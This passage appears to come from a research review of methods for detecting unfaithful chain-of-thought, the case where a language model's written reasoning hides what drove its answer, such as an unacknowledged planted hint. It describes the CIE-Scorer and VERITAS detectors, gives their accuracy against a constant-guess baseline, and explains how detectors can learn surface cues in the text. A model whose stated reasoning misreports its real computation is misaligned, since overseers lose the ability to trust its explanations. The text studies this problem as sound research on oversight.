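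In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a detector called CIE-Scorer on these labels. It selects a few important tokens in each sentence, draws an attribution graph for them, and compresses the graph into a vector. It then measures how much these "internal" vectors and the links between them differ from an "external" version built from the model's ordinary activations on the same sentences. The detector treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

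Shen and colleagues note that words such as discourse connectives can have high entropy without much content. When selecting tokens for the graph, they therefore also measure how much replacing a token changes the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions. A "therefore" that the model could swap for "so" would probably score low and be left out of the graph.

Training adjusts the vectors so that chains labelled faithful get small distances and chains labelled unfaithful get large ones, so the distance is not an independent measurement of faithfulness. Both versions also come from the model's activations, so the detector never directly compares the computation with the meaning of the text.

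Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to make the internal evidence readable. Their method, VERITAS, uses a *Jacobian lens*. This resembles the logit lens but first estimates how a change at an earlier layer usually affects the final one:

J = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ)

VERITAS multiplies an activation by J and converts the result into words. It compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question and finds the words that distinguish them at each layer and stage of the chain. It then trains a linear classifier on how strongly those words appear. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" appear more strongly in faithful chains. Average balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, was 75% with Qwen3-4B and 74% with Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing methods reached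 66% and 64%.

The main weakness is that most of the activations don't come from the model that wrote the chain. Wang and colleagues took finished chains from many models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fed them to Qwen or Llama. These activations show how one model processes another model's text, so they can't reveal any of the original model's computation that isn't reflected in the text.

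A classifier trained on Llama's activations kept 81–89% of its accuracy when applied to Qwen's, as would be expected if both models respond to the same features of the text. The comparison also lacks a text-only classifier trained on the same labels. In Li and colleagues' security study, that kind of classifier performed as well as the activation probes.

The label counts that Wang and colleagues give for FaithCoT-Bench also put CIE-Scorer's results in perspective. Labelling every chain "faithful" would be as accurate as the share in the second column:

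| Questions | Chains labelled faithful | Language-model judge | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 68% | 52.9% | 69.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 72% | 61.1% | 78.0% |
| Algebra | 77% | 73.7% | 77.0% |
| Biomedicine | 60% | 70.2% | 78.0% |

On logic and algebra, CIE-Scorer's accuracy is about the same as that of the constant guess. The comparison is approximate, because the shares cover chains from all four models and Shen and colleagues used Llama's. A constant guess would also catch no unfaithful chains, and CIE-Scorer's F1 scores of 61–80% indicate that it catches a good number. (A second table in the paper swaps the accuracies for algebra and biomedicine.)

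Planted hints partly avoid the problem. BonaFide, another dataset that Wang and colleagues use, keeps only chains that follow a hint to a wrong answer, so the hint very probably influenced the answer. But each chain's label still depends on whether its text acknowledges the hint, so a detector can learn to recognise acknowledgements without using any evidence about the computation.

Interventions could supply labels that don't come from the text, because researchers would know at least one cause of the answer before reading the model's explanation. In the Dallas example, they know that the answer "Sacramento" came from California because they replaced Texas with California in the activations. They could make the same replacement while a model writes out its steps, then check whether the steps mention California, still mention Texas, or reach Sacramento some other way. Such edits might push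 the model into unnatural states, and reasoning that is faithful under them might not be faithful otherwise.
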